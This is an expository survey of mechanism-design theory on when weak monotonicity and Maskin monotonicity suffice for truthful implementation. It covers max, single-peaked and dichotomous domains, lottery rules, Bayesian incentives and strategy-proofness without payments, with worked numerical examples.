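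Agarwal and Roy, in *Sufficiency of Weak Monotonicity for Implementability in Max Domains*, prove that weak monotonicity is nevertheless enough for implementability with any number of items. Rakesh Vohra had studied the two-item case in 2011. Agarwal and Roy show that a rule with no negative cycles of fewer than $k$ types can't have a negative cycle of $k$ types. Given such a cycle, they construct a new type for whom every outcome would create a shorter negative cycle.

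In the three-type example with no truthful prices, for instance, a fourth type with values of 0, 53 and 77 for $a$, $b$ and $c$ could not get any of the three. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are schools, the rule could also give her a set of them. Suppose she gets $b$ and $c$ together, which are worth 77 to her because $c$ is the better school. The second type, who values $b$ at 60 and $c$ at 85, gets $b$ and would value both schools at 25 more than $b$ alone. The fourth type values both at only 24 more than $b$ alone, so giving her both violates weak monotonicity in the same way as giving her $c$ alone. The same reasoning excludes every other set of schools.

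### Single-peaked values

Suppose the outcomes have a natural order, such as three possible sites for a station along a road. An agent's values are single-peaked if she has a favourite site and her value falls as the station moves away from it in either direction. A resident with values 10, 5 and 0 for the three sites and one with values 0, 1 and 10 both have single-peaked values. The average of their values is 5, 3 and 5, which is lowest at the middle site and so not single-peaked, and the domain of single-peaked values is therefore not convex.

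Mishra, Pramanik and Roy, in *Implementation in multidimensional domains with ordinal restrictions*, prove that a deterministic rule on the single-peaked domain is implementable exactly when it is weakly monotone. Checking weak monotonicity locally is enough, and a mechanism that prevents small misreports also prevents large ones.

According to Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy, the main result also follows from their conditions. A straight line between two single-peaked types may leave the domain, but one can choose a different endpoint. Suppose the rule gives the third site to the resident with values 0, 1 and 10. A resident with values 0, 12 and 22 must get the third site too, because the third site's advantage over each of the others is larger for her. On the straight line from the resident with values 10, 5 and 0 to this new one, the second site overtakes the first before the third overtakes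 the second, so the peak moves from the first site to the second to the third and no dip appears.

### Ordered types

Gaps between types also do no harm when types and outcomes are ordered and single-crossing holds. *On the Computational Complexity of Mechanism Design in Single-Crossing Settings* (2023) proves this and a converse. The rules that never give a higher type a lower outcome are all implementable exactly when, for every two outcomes, the advantage of the higher one over the lower one never falls as the type rises.

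The converse has a short proof, which constructs a rule that respects the order but isn't even weakly monotone wherever the condition fails. In the truck-leasing example, such a rule gives the large firm two trucks and the other firms one each, although the medium firm values a second truck more than the large firm does.

### Acceptable and unacceptable outcomes

Checking pairs is not always enough on a non-convex domain, even for deterministic rules. *Implementation in multidimensional dichotomous domains* (Mishra and Roy, 2013) studies agents who value every acceptable outcome at the same amount and every other outcome at 0. For example, a traveller may value a flight at 200 if it leaves at a time that suits her and at 0 otherwise. Both the amount and the set of acceptable outcomes are private information.

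The average of two such types is usually a different kind of type. If one agent values $a$ and $b$ at 2 and $c$ at 0, and another values $a$ and $c$ at 3 and $b$ at 0, their average values for $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 2.5, 1 and 1.5.

The following rule, based on an example from Mishra and Roy, is weakly monotone but not implementable. It gives $c$ to everyone who accepts $c$. The others get:

| Acceptable outcomes | Value below 2 | Value from 2 to 5 | Value above 5 |
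|---|---|---|---|
| Only $a$ | $c$ | $c$ | $a$ |
| Only $b$ | $c$ | $b$ | $b$ |
| $a$ and $b$ | $c$ | $b$ | $a$ |

Outcome $a$ must cost at least 5 more than $c$, or an agent who accepts only $a$ and values it at just under 5 would claim a higher value. Outcome $b$ can cost at most 2 more than $c$, or an agent who accepts only $b$ and values it at 2 would prefer $c$. So $a$ costs at least 3 more than $b$. But the rule gives $a$ to an agent who accepts both and values either at more than 5, and she would prefer $b$ at its lower price. The contradiction requires three types of agent. If the rule gave her $b$ instead, prices of 5 for $a$, 2 for $b$ and 0 for $c$ would make it incentive compatible.

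Mishra and Roy prove that a rule on a rich domain is implementable exactly when no cycle of two or three types has negative length. A domain is rich in this sense if values can be any positive number up to some limit and if, for every outcome that anyone accepts, some types accept only that outcome.

The implementable rules also have a direct description. Each outcome has a cutoff, and at least one cutoff is zero. An agent whose value is above the lowest cutoff among her acceptable outcomes gets an acceptable outcome with that cutoff. If her value is below it, she gets an unacceptable outcome whose cutoff is zero. The rule is truthful if each agent who gets an acceptable outcome pays its cutoff and everyone else pays nothing. Checking pairs is enough to establish the cutoffs, but not to ensure that an agent gets the cheapest of the outcomes she accepts.

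Mishra and Roy use this to find the mechanism that earns a seller the most when each buyer can have at most one item. Suppose an airline has one morning seat and one evening seat, and each traveller's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. As in Myerson's auction with one buyer, serving a traveller with value $v$ brings in $2v - 10$ on average. The airline therefore ignores travellers with values below 5 and assigns the seats to maximize the sum of $2v - 10$ over the travellers who get a seat they accept. If Ann has a value of 9 and accepts either seat, and Ben has a value of 7 and can travel only in the morning, Ann gets the evening seat, Ben gets the morning one, and each pays 5. If Ann can also travel only in the morning, she gets that seat for 7 and Ben gets nothing.

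Single-minded bidders in an auction form a well-known domain of this kind that is not rich. Each bidder wants one particular bundle and values any larger bundle containing it equally. Only bidders who want everything on sale accept just one outcome, and checking cycles of three is no longer enough. Mishra and Roy give an exact condition that also covers this case. It applies to chains of types in which the first type gets an outcome she does not accept, the second gets an outcome the first would accept, the third gets an outcome the second would accept, and so on. Every type after the first must get an outcome she accepts herself, and her value must be at least as high as the first type's. On a rich domain, it is enough to check chains of up to three types, but single-minded bidders may require longer chains.

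## Lotteries, infinitely many outcomes and Bayesian incentives

On a convex domain, every weakly monotone rule with finitely many outcomes is implementable. With infinitely many outcomes, this can fail even on a domain as simple as a square.

### A weakly monotone rule that no payments can repair

Suppose a seller has two identical units and one buyer, who values the first unit at $v_1$ and the second at $v_2$. Each value can be anything from 0 to 1. The seller assigns the units by lottery. If the buyer reports $(v_1, v_2)$, her chances of getting at least one unit and of getting both are

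$$x_1 = \frac{v_1 + 2v_2}{3}, \qquad\quad x_2 = \frac{v_2}{3}.$$

The lottery is worth $v_1x_1 + v_2x_2$ to her. Bikhchandani and colleagues give this example in their supplement and credit it to an anonymous referee.

The rule is weakly monotone. If her values change by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the chances change by $(d_1+2d_2)/3$ and $d_2/3$. Weak monotonicity requires that this change in the lottery be worth at least as much at the new values as at the old ones. The difference is

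$$d_1 \cdot \frac{d_1 + 2d_2}{3} + d_2 \cdot \frac{d_2}{3} \;=\; \frac{(d_1+d_2)^2}{3},$$

which is never negative.

But no payments make the rule truthful. Under truthful payments, the two chances would be the slopes of the buyer's utility, so their rates of change would have to be symmetric, as with the apples and pears earlier. Here are the actual rates, with a row for each chance and a column for each value:

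$$\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two off-diagonal rates are 2/3 and 0, so the rule is not the gradient of any function.

The problem appears when we compare a buyer who values both units at 0 with one who values both at 1. If we raise the second value before the first, truthful utility rises by 1/6 and then by 5/6, for a total of 1. If we raise the first value before the second, it rises by 1/6 each time, for a total of 1/3. The two totals would have to be equal, because the buyer at $(1,1)$ can have only one truthful utility.

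We can also find a negative cycle by going clockwise round the square, stopping at each corner and at the midpoint of each side. As before, the length of an edge is what the type at its end gains, before payments, by telling the truth instead of reporting the type at its start.

| Type | Chance of at least one unit | Chance of both | Length of the edge from the previous type, in twelfths |
|---|---|---|---|
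| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0.5) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| (0.5, 1) | 5/6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1/3 | 2 |
| (1, 0.5) | 2/3 | 1/6 | −5 |
| (1, 0) | 1/3 | 0 | −4 |
| (0.5, 0) | 1/6 | 0 | −1 |

The edge into the first row comes from the last row. The lengths sum to −4/12, or −1/3. The payment can rise along an edge by at most the edge's length, so going around the cycle, every type's payment would have to be at least 1/3 lower than itself, which is impossible.

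The midpoints matter because the cycle through the four corners alone has length 0. With $n$ equal steps on each side, the length is $-\tfrac{2}{3}(1 - \tfrac{1}{n})$. As $n$ grows, this approaches $-\tfrac{2}{3}$, the negative of the gap between the two utilities.

The same cycle fits into a square of any size inside the domain, and its length is $-h^2/3$ when the square has side $h$. Because this length is negative however small the square is, no payments would make the rule truthful even if the seller knew the buyer's values to within a thousandth.

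### What pairs of types leave out

Now suppose the seller offers the two units only as a pair, and the buyer gets the pair with probability $(v_1+v_2)/3$. The buyer then gets each unit with that probability, so the weak monotonicity check again gives $(d_1+d_2)^2/3$ for every pair of types.

Charging the buyer $(v_1+v_2)^2/6$, whether or not she gets the units, makes this rule truthful. If she values the pair at $s$ and reports a total of $r$, her expected utility is $sr/3 - r^2/6$, which is highest at $r = s$.

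So two rules can give the same result in the check for every pair of types, although only one of them is implementable. The original rule adds $v_2/3$ to the new rule's first probability and subtracts $v_1/3$ from its second. When the buyer's values change by $(d_1, d_2)$, this extra part changes by $(d_2, -d_1)/3$, which is at right angles to the change in values, so it contributes $(d_1d_2 - d_2d_1)/3 = 0$ to the check. If we draw the extra part as an arrow at each type, the arrows circle the origin.

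Checking triples as well as pairs would not solve the problem. Berger and colleagues report that, for every $k \ge 3$, Archer and Kleinberg constructed a rule with infinitely many outcomes that has a negative cycle of $k+1$ types but none of $k$ or fewer.

Rotations show how this can happen. Suppose a buyer of two divisible goods gets fixed basic quantities plus an adjustment. To find the adjustment, take the difference between her report and some central type, and turn it through 45 degrees. Going round a regular polygon with $n$ corners centred on that type, in the direction of the turn, gives a cycle whose length is proportional to

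$$\cos 45^\circ - \cos\!\left(\frac{360^\circ}{n} - 45^\circ\right).$$

This is positive for a triangle, zero for a square and negative for a pentagon. The shortest negative cycles under this rule have five types. With a smaller turn, they would have more.

### Lotteries are not the cause

Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge that leaving lotteries out of their theorem may be a limitation. Others had shown that a monopolist selling several products can earn strictly more by using lotteries. The two-unit example could suggest that weak monotonicity is no longer sufficient for incentive compatibility as soon as a rule involves chance.

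The convex-domain theorem of Ashlagi and colleagues allows any finite number of different lotteries, so chance does not cause the failure. A rule without chance can also fail. If the two chances become litres of cider and litres of perry, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the buyer's values per litre, the arithmetic is the same, so the rule is weakly monotone but not implementable. The theorem also extends to quantities, as long as the rule assigns only finitely many different bundles.

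What makes the two-unit example possible is that the rule uses infinitely many different lotteries, even though each one is over only three outcomes: no units, one or two. Suppose the seller instead rounds each reported value down to a multiple of 0.1 before applying the rule, which leaves 121 lotteries. The rule is now no longer weakly monotone:

| Buyer's values | Rounded values | Chance of at least one unit | Chance of both |
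|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 and 0.09 | 0.1 and 0 | 1/30 | 0 |
| 0.01 and 0.10 | 0 and 0.1 | 2/30 | 1/30 |

Both chances are 1/30 higher for the second buyer than for the first. That increase is worth 0.28/30 to the first buyer but only 0.11/30 to the second, so the rule violates monotonicity.

A finer grid would not help. If rounding hardly changes the probabilities, the cycle around the square still has negative length, so by the theorem some pair of types violates weak monotonicity.

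On a non-convex domain, weak monotonicity can fail to guarantee incentive compatibility even with only three lotteries, as in the pinwheel example with an apple and a pear. It is still sufficient for some sets of lotteries. Berger and colleagues consider an agent who values two goods together only as much as the better of them, like a family in a town that might build school $a$, school $b$ or both. They show that weak monotonicity is enough if the rule uses finitely many lotteries and, of any two of them, one gives a higher chance of $a$ alone and a lower chance of $b$ alone. As the family's value for $a$ minus its value for $b$ rises, the advantage of that lottery over the other never falls, so this difference orders the types just as a single-number type would.

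### The missing condition

In 2006, Bikhchandani and colleagues listed as an open question whether an intuitive condition could be added to weak monotonicity to cover rules with lotteries. For convex domains, the condition is that the utility gain between any two types is the same along every route.

As before, $G(v,w)$ is the gain in truthful utility that the rule implies along the straight line from $v$ to $w$. Archer and Kleinberg call a rule vortex-free if every type has a neighbourhood in which $G$ sums to zero around every triangle with that type at one corner. They prove that on a convex domain, a rule is implementable if and only if it is vortex-free and weakly monotone. It is enough to check both conditions near each type. The theorem places no limit on the number of outcomes, and it even covers types that take infinitely many numbers to describe, such as a buyer's value for every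 possible quantity of water.

With finitely many outcomes, weak monotonicity ensures that the gains around a small triangle sum to zero, but it doesn't in the two-unit example. The gains around the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are 1/600, −2/600 and −1/600, which sum to −1/300. In general, the size of the total is 2/3 of the triangle's area and its sign depends on the direction, so the total is never zero.

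To test a smooth rule that assigns quantities or chances, a designer needs only the matrix $M$ of its rates of change. The rule is vortex-free exactly when $M$ is symmetric everywhere, and weakly monotone exactly when $d \cdot Md \ge 0$ everywhere for every direction $d$. With two goods, the designer checks one equation and a few inequalities at each type, instead of every finite cycle.

Neither condition implies the other. The two-unit rule is weakly monotone but not vortex-free. Now suppose an agent's type is a single number and her chance of winning falls as that number rises. This rule is not weakly monotone, but it is vortex-free, because the three corners of any triangle lie on one line and every gain along it cancels on the return.

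#### From long edges to short ones

Müller, Perea and Wolf, in *Weak Monotonicity and Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility*, prove a similar theorem by adding stops to a cycle. Their proof uses a property that they call decomposition monotonicity. For any type $m$ on the line between $v$ and $w$, it requires

$$\ell(v,w) \;\ge\; \ell(v,m) + \ell(m,w).$$

In words, the gain from a large lie, before payments, is at most the sum of the gains from the smaller lies along the way.

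If values are linear in the type, this follows from weak monotonicity. Write $x(v)$ for the quantities or chances that type $v$ gets. The left side minus the right side is then

$$(w - m)\cdot\bigl(x(m) - x(v)\bigr).$$

Since $m$ lies between $v$ and $w$, the step from $m$ to $w$ points in the same direction as the step from $v$ to $m$. Weak monotonicity for $v$ and $m$ therefore makes the expression non-negative.

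So adding a stop never makes a cycle longer. This is why the length of the cycle round the square fell from 0 with four stops to −1/3 with eight. As the stops become denser, the length approaches minus the sum of the gains $G$ round the cycle. Müller and colleagues require path independence, which means that the total gain from one type to another is the same by every route. The gains round any closed path then add up to zero, so the limit is zero. The original cycle is at least as long as the limit, so its length can't be negative.

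Decomposition monotonicity can fail if values are not linear. It fails in the earlier example where the parameter ranges from 0 to 3 and weak monotonicity was not enough. Before payments, type 0 gains 2 by claiming to be type 3, but type 0 gains nothing by claiming to be type 1.5, and type 1.5 gains nothing by claiming to be type 3. Müller and colleagues prove that if the type is a single parameter ranging over an interval, weak monotonicity is enough whenever decomposition monotonicity holds.

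With several parameters and non-linear values, Berger and colleagues replace integrals with shortest paths along each line. They assume that truthful payments along any line are unique up to a constant. Under this assumption, a rule is implementable exactly when it is implementable along every line and the shortest-path lengths along the three sides of every triangle sum to zero.

#### Paying a forecaster

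The same mathematics applies to payments for honest forecasts. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, treat auctions and forecasting rewards as cases of one model. In both, a person's expected payoff from a given report is linear in her private information, which for a forecaster is a list of probabilities.

Suppose a forecaster reports a chance $r$ of rain and a chance $s$ of snow. Her employer decides to pay a bonus of $(r+2s)/3$ if it rains and $s/3$ if it snows, on top of a basic fee that may depend on the forecast. Her expected bonus has the same form as the buyer's expected value in the two-unit example, and the fee has the role of the payment with its sign reversed. No choice of fee makes her honest. If the bonus is $(r+s)/3$ in both cases, a fee of $-(r+s)^2/6$ does. (The employer can add a constant so that she never has to pay.)

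### Bayesian incentive compatibility

Bayesian incentive compatibility requires truth to be best only on average, if the others tell the truth and the agent has correct beliefs about how their types are distributed. Write $E$ for the average over the others' types $v_{-i}$. A mechanism with rule $f$ and payments $p_i$ is Bayesian incentive compatible if, for every agent $i$, true type $v_i$ and false report $v_i'$,

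$$E\bigl[v_i(f(v_i, v_{-i})) - p_i(v_i, v_{-i})\bigr] \;\ge\; E\bigl[v_i(f(v_i', v_{-i})) - p_i(v_i', v_{-i})\bigr].$$

Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a mechanism is strategy-proof if and only if it is Bayesian incentive compatible for all possible beliefs, a result they attribute to John Ledyard.

An agent who doesn't know the others' types sees any rule as a lottery. Her report determines how likely each outcome is, and those probabilities can vary continuously with the report even if the rule never uses chance. For example, in an auction that gives the item to the highest bidder, a bidder who reports $v$ against one rival, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, wins with probability $v/10$. This causes no difficulty when each type is a single number, but when types consist of several numbers, a deterministic rule with three outcomes can fail in the same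 way as the two-unit lottery.

To construct such a rule, give the buyer in the two-unit example a rival who values each unit at $t$, where $t$ is drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$. The buyer gets both units if $t$ is below $v_2/3$, one if $t$ is at least $v_2/3$ but below $(v_1+2v_2)/3$, and none otherwise. The rival gets the rest. Some payments make truthful reporting optimal for the rival, since a higher $t$ never gets her fewer units. But the buyer, who doesn't know $t$, faces the same chances $x_1$ and $x_2$ as before, so no payments make truthful reporting optimal for her on average.

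If the buyer's incentives had to hold for each $t$ separately, a single pair of types would expose the problem. At $t = 0.2$, a buyer with values 0.5 and 0 gets nothing, while a buyer with values 0 and 0.4 gets one unit, although the first unit is worth nothing to her. This violates weak monotonicity. Averaging over $t$ hides the violation:

| Rival's value $t$ | Units at (0.5, 0) | Units at (0, 0.4) | Change in the value of the extra unit | Contribution to the average |
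|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.133 | 1 | 2 | +0.4 | +0.0533 |
| From 0.133 to 0.167 | 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| From 0.167 to 0.267 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.0500 |
| Above 0.267 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The average is slightly positive, at 0.0033, so the averaged rule passes the check for this pair.

#### The theorem of Müller, Perea and Wolf

Müller and colleagues first show that Rochet's theorem extends to Bayesian incentives. Payments can make the rule Bayesian incentive compatible exactly when no agent's graph has a negative cycle. The length of an edge is now the average gain from telling the truth instead of a particular lie. Each agent has one graph, whereas for strategy-proofness she has a separate one for every set of reports by the others.

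They then replace the cycle condition with a simpler one, under three assumptions in addition to quasi-linear utility:

- The agents' types are statistically independent.
- Each agent's set of types is convex.
- Each agent's value for an outcome is linear in her own type. It may also depend on the others' types, as when a painting is worth more to its owner if other people admire it, because she may want to resell it.

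The number of outcomes can be infinite. Let $B_i(t_i)$ be the list of slopes of agent $i$'s value with respect to her own type, averaged over the others' types, when she reports $t_i$. In the two-unit example, this list is $(x_1, x_2)$. Some payments make the rule Bayesian incentive compatible if and only if, for every agent,

1. $\bigl(B_i(t_i) - B_i(t_i')\bigr)\cdot(t_i - t_i') \ge 0$ for every two types $t_i$ and $t_i'$, which is weak monotonicity on average;
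2. the integral of $B_i$ from one type to another is the same along every path.

If each type is a single number, the second condition always holds, and the theorem reduces to Myerson's.

The integral also gives the agent's expected utility, up to a constant, and subtracting this utility from her expected value gives her expected payment. The designer can let the actual payment depend on the others' reports in any way that leaves her expected payment unchanged, or make it depend on her own report alone.

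#### Why the types must be independent

To derive weak monotonicity, we add the truth-telling inequalities of two types and cancel the payments. With Bayesian incentives, the payments are averages based on the agent's beliefs about the others' types, so they cancel only if both types have the same beliefs. If an agent's type is informative about the others' types, her beliefs depend on it, and some payments may make truth-telling optimal even though the rule is not weakly monotone.

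Suppose Ann values an item at either 3 or 5, and the rule gives it to her only if she reports 3. With independent types, no payments could make her honest. But suppose Ben's type is high with probability 0.8 if Ann's value is 5, and 0.2 if it is 3. The designer can attach a bet to a report of 5, so that Ann receives 10 if Ben reports high and pays 10 if he reports low. If her value is 5, she expects to gain 6 from the bet, which is more than the 5 she would get from the item by reporting 3. If her value is 3, she expects to lose 6, so she reports 3 and takes the item.

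## Maskin monotonicity and strategy-proofness without payments

Weak monotonicity depends on how much more an agent values one outcome than another, so it can't be applied when agents report only rankings, as in elections and school assignments. In those settings, economists use Eric Maskin's monotonicity condition instead.

Write $L(R_i, x)$ for the set of outcomes that agent $i$ ranks no higher than $x$ when her ranking is $R_i$. Economists call this the lower contour set of $x$. It includes $x$ itself and anything tied with it. A rule is Maskin monotonic if, whenever it picks $x$ for the rankings $R_1, \dots, R_n$ and

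$$L(R_i, x) \subseteq L(R_i', x) \quad \text{for every agent } i,$$

it also picks $x$ for the rankings $R_1', \dots, R_n'$. In words, a chosen outcome stays chosen as long as nothing overtakes it in anyone's ranking.

Suppose Ben ranks a park first, then a library, a pool and a rink, and the rule picks the library. If he moves the library to the top, or swaps the pool and the rink, Maskin monotonicity requires the town to still build the library. If he moves the pool above the library, the condition no longer restricts the outcome, and the town could build even the rink.

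The town's rule, which chooses between a library and a pool by adding up reported values, is weakly monotone but not Maskin monotonic. When Ben raised his reported value for the pool from 20 to 30, the decision switched from the library to the pool, even though he ranked the pool above the library in both reports.

Without payments, the incentive constraints contain no unknown prices to cancel. If the outcome moves from $x$ to $y$ when an agent changes her ranking, strategy-proofness requires that $x$ is at least as good as $y$ in the old ranking and $y$ is at least as good as $x$ in the new one. If her rankings have no ties, $y$ must have moved from below $x$ to above it. Maskin monotonicity only requires that some alternative has done so, so it looks like the weaker condition.

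Maskin introduced the condition in 1977 for a different purpose, to study games in which every Nash equilibrium leads to the outcome that the rule picks. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's strategy is best given what the others actually do. Suppose an equilibrium leads to $x$, and the rankings then change but no outcome overtakes $x$ in any agent's ranking. No deviation has become attractive, so the same strategies are still an equilibrium, and the rule must still pick $x$.

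Klaus and Bochet (2011), in *The relation between monotonicity and strategy-proofness*, also use a version of Maskin monotonicity in which only one agent changes her ranking. If nothing moves above what she gets, she must still get it. When everyone shares the same outcome, as with a library, this version is equivalent to Maskin monotonicity, because we can change the rankings one agent at a time and the outcome stays the same at each step. It is weaker when each agent gets her own share of something, because it allows the other agents' shares to change.

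### When monotonicity implies strategy-proofness

Klaus and Bochet's richness condition, R1, requires that whenever a ranking in the domain places $y$ above $x$, the domain also contains a ranking that puts $y$ at the top, possibly tied, and places no alternative above $x$ that was not already above it. On any domain that satisfies R1, the one-agent version of monotonicity implies strategy-proofness.

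Suppose that Ben gains by lying under a monotonic rule. He gets the library if he tells the truth and the pool, which he prefers, if he lies:

| Ben's report | Ranking, best first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| True | Park, pool, library, rink | Library |
| False | Rink, pool, park, library | Pool |
| Test | Pool, park, library, rink | ? |

Only the rink is below the library in the true ranking, and it is still below the library in the test ranking, so the rule must pick the library. But the pool is at the top of the test ranking, so no project has overtaken it in the move from the false ranking, and the rule must also pick the pool. It can't pick both, so a monotonic rule can't reward this lie.

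The same proof works for any profitable lie. Suppose the truth leads to $x$ and the lie to a better outcome $y$. Condition R1 provides the test ranking, where monotonicity would require the rule to choose both $x$ and $y$, which is impossible. The theorems about payments also relied on adding a type for which every outcome would be a violation.

If the domain contains all strict rankings, we get the test ranking by moving $y$ to the top. Single-peaked domains also contain the test ranking. Suppose a station can be built at any point from 0 to 1, and a resident's favourite site is 0.6. She is indifferent between 0.4 and 0.8 and prefers every site between them to either one. If $x$ is 0.8 and $y$ is 0.5, the test ranking has its peak at 0.5 and still ranks 0.4 and 0.8 equally. It falls more steeply to the left of the peak than to the right, which single-peakedness allows.

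Klaus and Bochet extend this to locations on a map. They assume that moving a location straight towards a resident's favourite always makes it better for her, and that the locations she likes at least as much as any given one form a convex set. Without convexity, the test ranking may not exist.

### Ranking sites by distance

Now suppose that residents rank sites only by distance from their favourite. A resident with a peak at 0.5 then prefers every site between 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.8 itself. A resident with a peak at 0.6 ranks the sites between 0.2 and 0.4 below 0.8, so the ranking with a peak at 0.5 fails the test. The domain has no other ranking with 0.5 at the top.

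Klaus and Bochet use this gap to construct a monotonic rule that is not strategy-proof. In a version with simple numbers, the rule depends only on the preferences of one resident, Ann. It picks her favourite site if that site is at most 0.5, and picks 0.8 otherwise.

If Ann's favourite is 0.6, reporting it truthfully gets her 0.8, which is 0.2 away. If she reports 0.5 instead, she gets 0.5, which is only 0.1 away.

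The rule is nevertheless monotonic. If Ann's peak is at most 0.5, she gets her favourite site. Any other peak would put another site above it, so monotonicity requires nothing when her peak changes. If her peak $p$ is above 0.5, she gets 0.8, and we have to check that no change to a peak of 0.5 or less leaves 0.8 without new sites above it:

- If $p$ is at most 0.8, the sites between $2p - 0.8$ and 0.8 are better for her than 0.8. The lower limit is above 0.2. Moving the peak to 0.5 or less lowers this limit, so new sites overtake 0.8.
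- If $p$ is above 0.8, every site below 0.8 is worse for her than 0.8. Moving the peak to 0.5 or less lifts the new peak above it.

Klaus and Bochet state the example for any cutoff $c_1$ and any fallback site $c_2$ above it, but on the interval from 0 to 1 it works only if $c_1$ is at least half of $c_2$. With a cutoff of 0.3 and a fallback of 0.8, Ann gets 0.8 if her peak is 0.35 and 0.2 if her peak is 0.2. In both cases, the sites she prefers to 0.8 are exactly those below it. Moving her peak from 0.35 to 0.2 therefore puts no new site above 0.8 in her ranking, yet the outcome changes, so the rule is not monotonic.

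The same example applies to dividing a cake, where the number is Ann's share and Ben gets the rest. If each ranks shares by distance from an ideal share, the rule is monotonic, but Ann can still gain by lying.

### The richness condition of 1979

Condition R1 fails if people always want more of every good, because a bundle can't be at the top of a ranking when a larger one is possible. Dasgupta and colleagues had already used a condition that covers this case. It doesn't require $y$ to be at the top. It starts from both the true ranking $R$, which leads to $x$, and the false ranking $R'$, which leads to $y$, and asks for another ranking $R''$ with

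$$L(R, x) \subseteq L(R'', x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad L(R', y) \subseteq L(R'', y).$$

Monotonicity then requires both $x$ and $y$ at $R''$, which is the same contradiction.

For bundles of goods, Dasgupta and colleagues construct $R''$ from utility functions $u$ for the true ranking and $u'$ for the false one. Only the order of the utilities matters, and the agent truly prefers $y$ to $x$, so we can always rescale $u'$ until $u'(x) = u(x)$ and $u'(y) \le u(y)$. The utility function for $R''$ assigns each bundle the smaller of its two utilities. The utility of $x$ is still $u(x)$, and no other bundle's utility is higher than under $u$, so no bundle has overtaken $x$ relative to the true ranking. Likewise, none has overtaken $y$ relative to the false one. The new ranking is still continuous, strictly increasing in every good and strictly convex, as Dasgupta and colleagues require of every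 ranking in this domain.

Their definition later needed a correction. Bochet and Klaus (2007), in *A Note on Dasgupta, Hammond, and Maskin's (1979) Domain Richness Condition*, report a domain that is rich by the 1979 definition and a monotonic rule on it that is not strategy-proof. They find that the proof is correct under the definition Maskin and Sjöström gave in 2002. The argument above works only if $R''$ exists whenever the agent truly prefers $y$ to $x$.

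Dasgupta and colleagues give quasi-linear preferences as an example of a domain that is not rich. To see what goes wrong, treat a project and Ben's payment together as one outcome. Suppose the town builds the library and charges Ben nothing if he reports that the pool is worth at most 25 more to him than the library. Otherwise, it builds the pool and charges him 15.

This rule is Maskin monotonic. If Ben gets the free library and no outcome moves above it in his ranking, the pool's extra value to him can't have risen, so he still gets the library. If he gets the pool for 15 and no outcome moves above that, the pool's extra value can't have fallen, so he still gets the pool. But if the pool is truly worth 20 more to him than the library, he can gain 5 by reporting 30 and getting the pool.

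Under $R''$, the pool would have to be worth at most 20 more than the library, so that nothing overtakes the free library, and at least 30 more, so that nothing overtakes the pool at 15. No type meets both conditions. The rule would remain Maskin monotonic whatever the town charged for the pool, but only a price difference of 25 makes it strategy-proof.

### When strategy-proofness implies monotonicity

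The converse needs a different condition, which Klaus and Bochet call R2. It requires that whenever an agent changes her ranking and nothing overtakes $x$, every other alternative she used to rank no higher than $x$ is now strictly worse than $x$.

On such a domain, every strategy-proof rule satisfies the one-agent version of monotonicity. Suppose the rule picks $x$ for the old ranking and some other outcome $y$ for the new one. The agent must not gain by reporting the new ranking when the old one is true, so $y$ is no better than $x$ in the old ranking. She must also not gain by reporting the old ranking when the new one is true, so $y$ is at least as good as $x$ in the new ranking. Condition R2 rules out this combination.

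If rankings have no ties, condition R2 always holds, since an outcome that was below $x$ can't reach $x$ without overtaking it. R2 also holds when residents rank sites by distance from their peak. For example, a resident with a peak at 0.6 is indifferent between sites 0.4 and 0.8. If the peak moves and nothing overtakes 0.8, the peak must have moved towards 0.8, which makes 0.4 strictly worse than 0.8.

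#### Ties

The full single-peaked domain violates condition R2. Suppose the station can go only at 0.2 or 0.8 and one resident decides. The rule picks the site she prefers, and if she is indifferent, it picks 0.2 if her peak is below 0.5 and 0.8 otherwise. She can't gain by lying, because the tie-break matters only when she is indifferent. But if her peak moves from 0.4 to 0.6 while she remains indifferent between the two sites, the outcome switches from 0.2 to 0.8, even though the sites she prefers to 0.2 are the same as before. Klaus and Bochet use a rule of this kind with a different tie-break.

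Berga and Moreno (2007) show in *Strategic Requirements with Indifference* that such tie-breaks are the only reason a strategy-proof rule can fail Maskin monotonicity on the single-peaked domain. They call a rule weakly non-bossy if an agent can't change the outcome by switching between two rankings when the agent is indifferent between the old and new outcomes under both. On this domain, a rule is Maskin monotonic exactly when it is strategy-proof and weakly non-bossy.

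The median rule has all these properties. With an odd number of residents, it picks the median of their favourite sites. A resident whose peak is below the median can change the outcome only by reporting a peak above it, which moves the station further from her. The same applies in reverse to a resident whose peak is above the median.

The rule is also monotonic. A resident whose peak is to the left of the median site ranks everything to the right of that site below it. If nothing overtakes the median site in her ranking, her new peak can't be to the right of it, so the median doesn't change. A resident whose peak is the median site must keep it as her peak.

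Other rules of this kind add fixed votes to the residents' own. With peaks at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the median is 0.3, and adding fixed votes at 0.6 and 0.7 raises it to 0.6. These rules belong to a family that Hervé Moulin described in 1980. Berga and Moreno prove that a strategy-proof rule on the single-peaked domain belongs to this family exactly when the sites it can pick form an interval.

Majority vote between two fixed sites, with ties going to the left one, is outside the family because its range has a gap. It is still strategy-proof and Maskin monotonic.

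#### Several favourites

The result changes when residents can have more than one favourite site. A ranking is single-plateaued if the favourites form an interval and sites get worse as they get farther from it on either side. Berga and Moreno show that only constant rules are Maskin monotonic on this domain.

The proof resembles the one for condition R1. Suppose a monotonic rule picks $x$ for one set of rankings and a different site $y$ for another. Let every resident report a plateau of sites tied for first that contains both. No site ranks above $x$ or $y$, so monotonicity requires the rule to pick both, which is impossible because it picks only one site. Even a rule that lets one resident choose between two sites is therefore not monotonic.

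Every monotonic rule on this domain is still strategy-proof, but this is of little use, so Berga and Moreno weaken monotonicity. In their version, the outcome has to stay the same only if the usual condition holds and everything that was strictly worse than the outcome is still strictly worse. A rule satisfies this version exactly when it is strategy-proof and weakly non-bossy, so a rule can again let one resident choose between two sites, as long as a fixed site wins ties.

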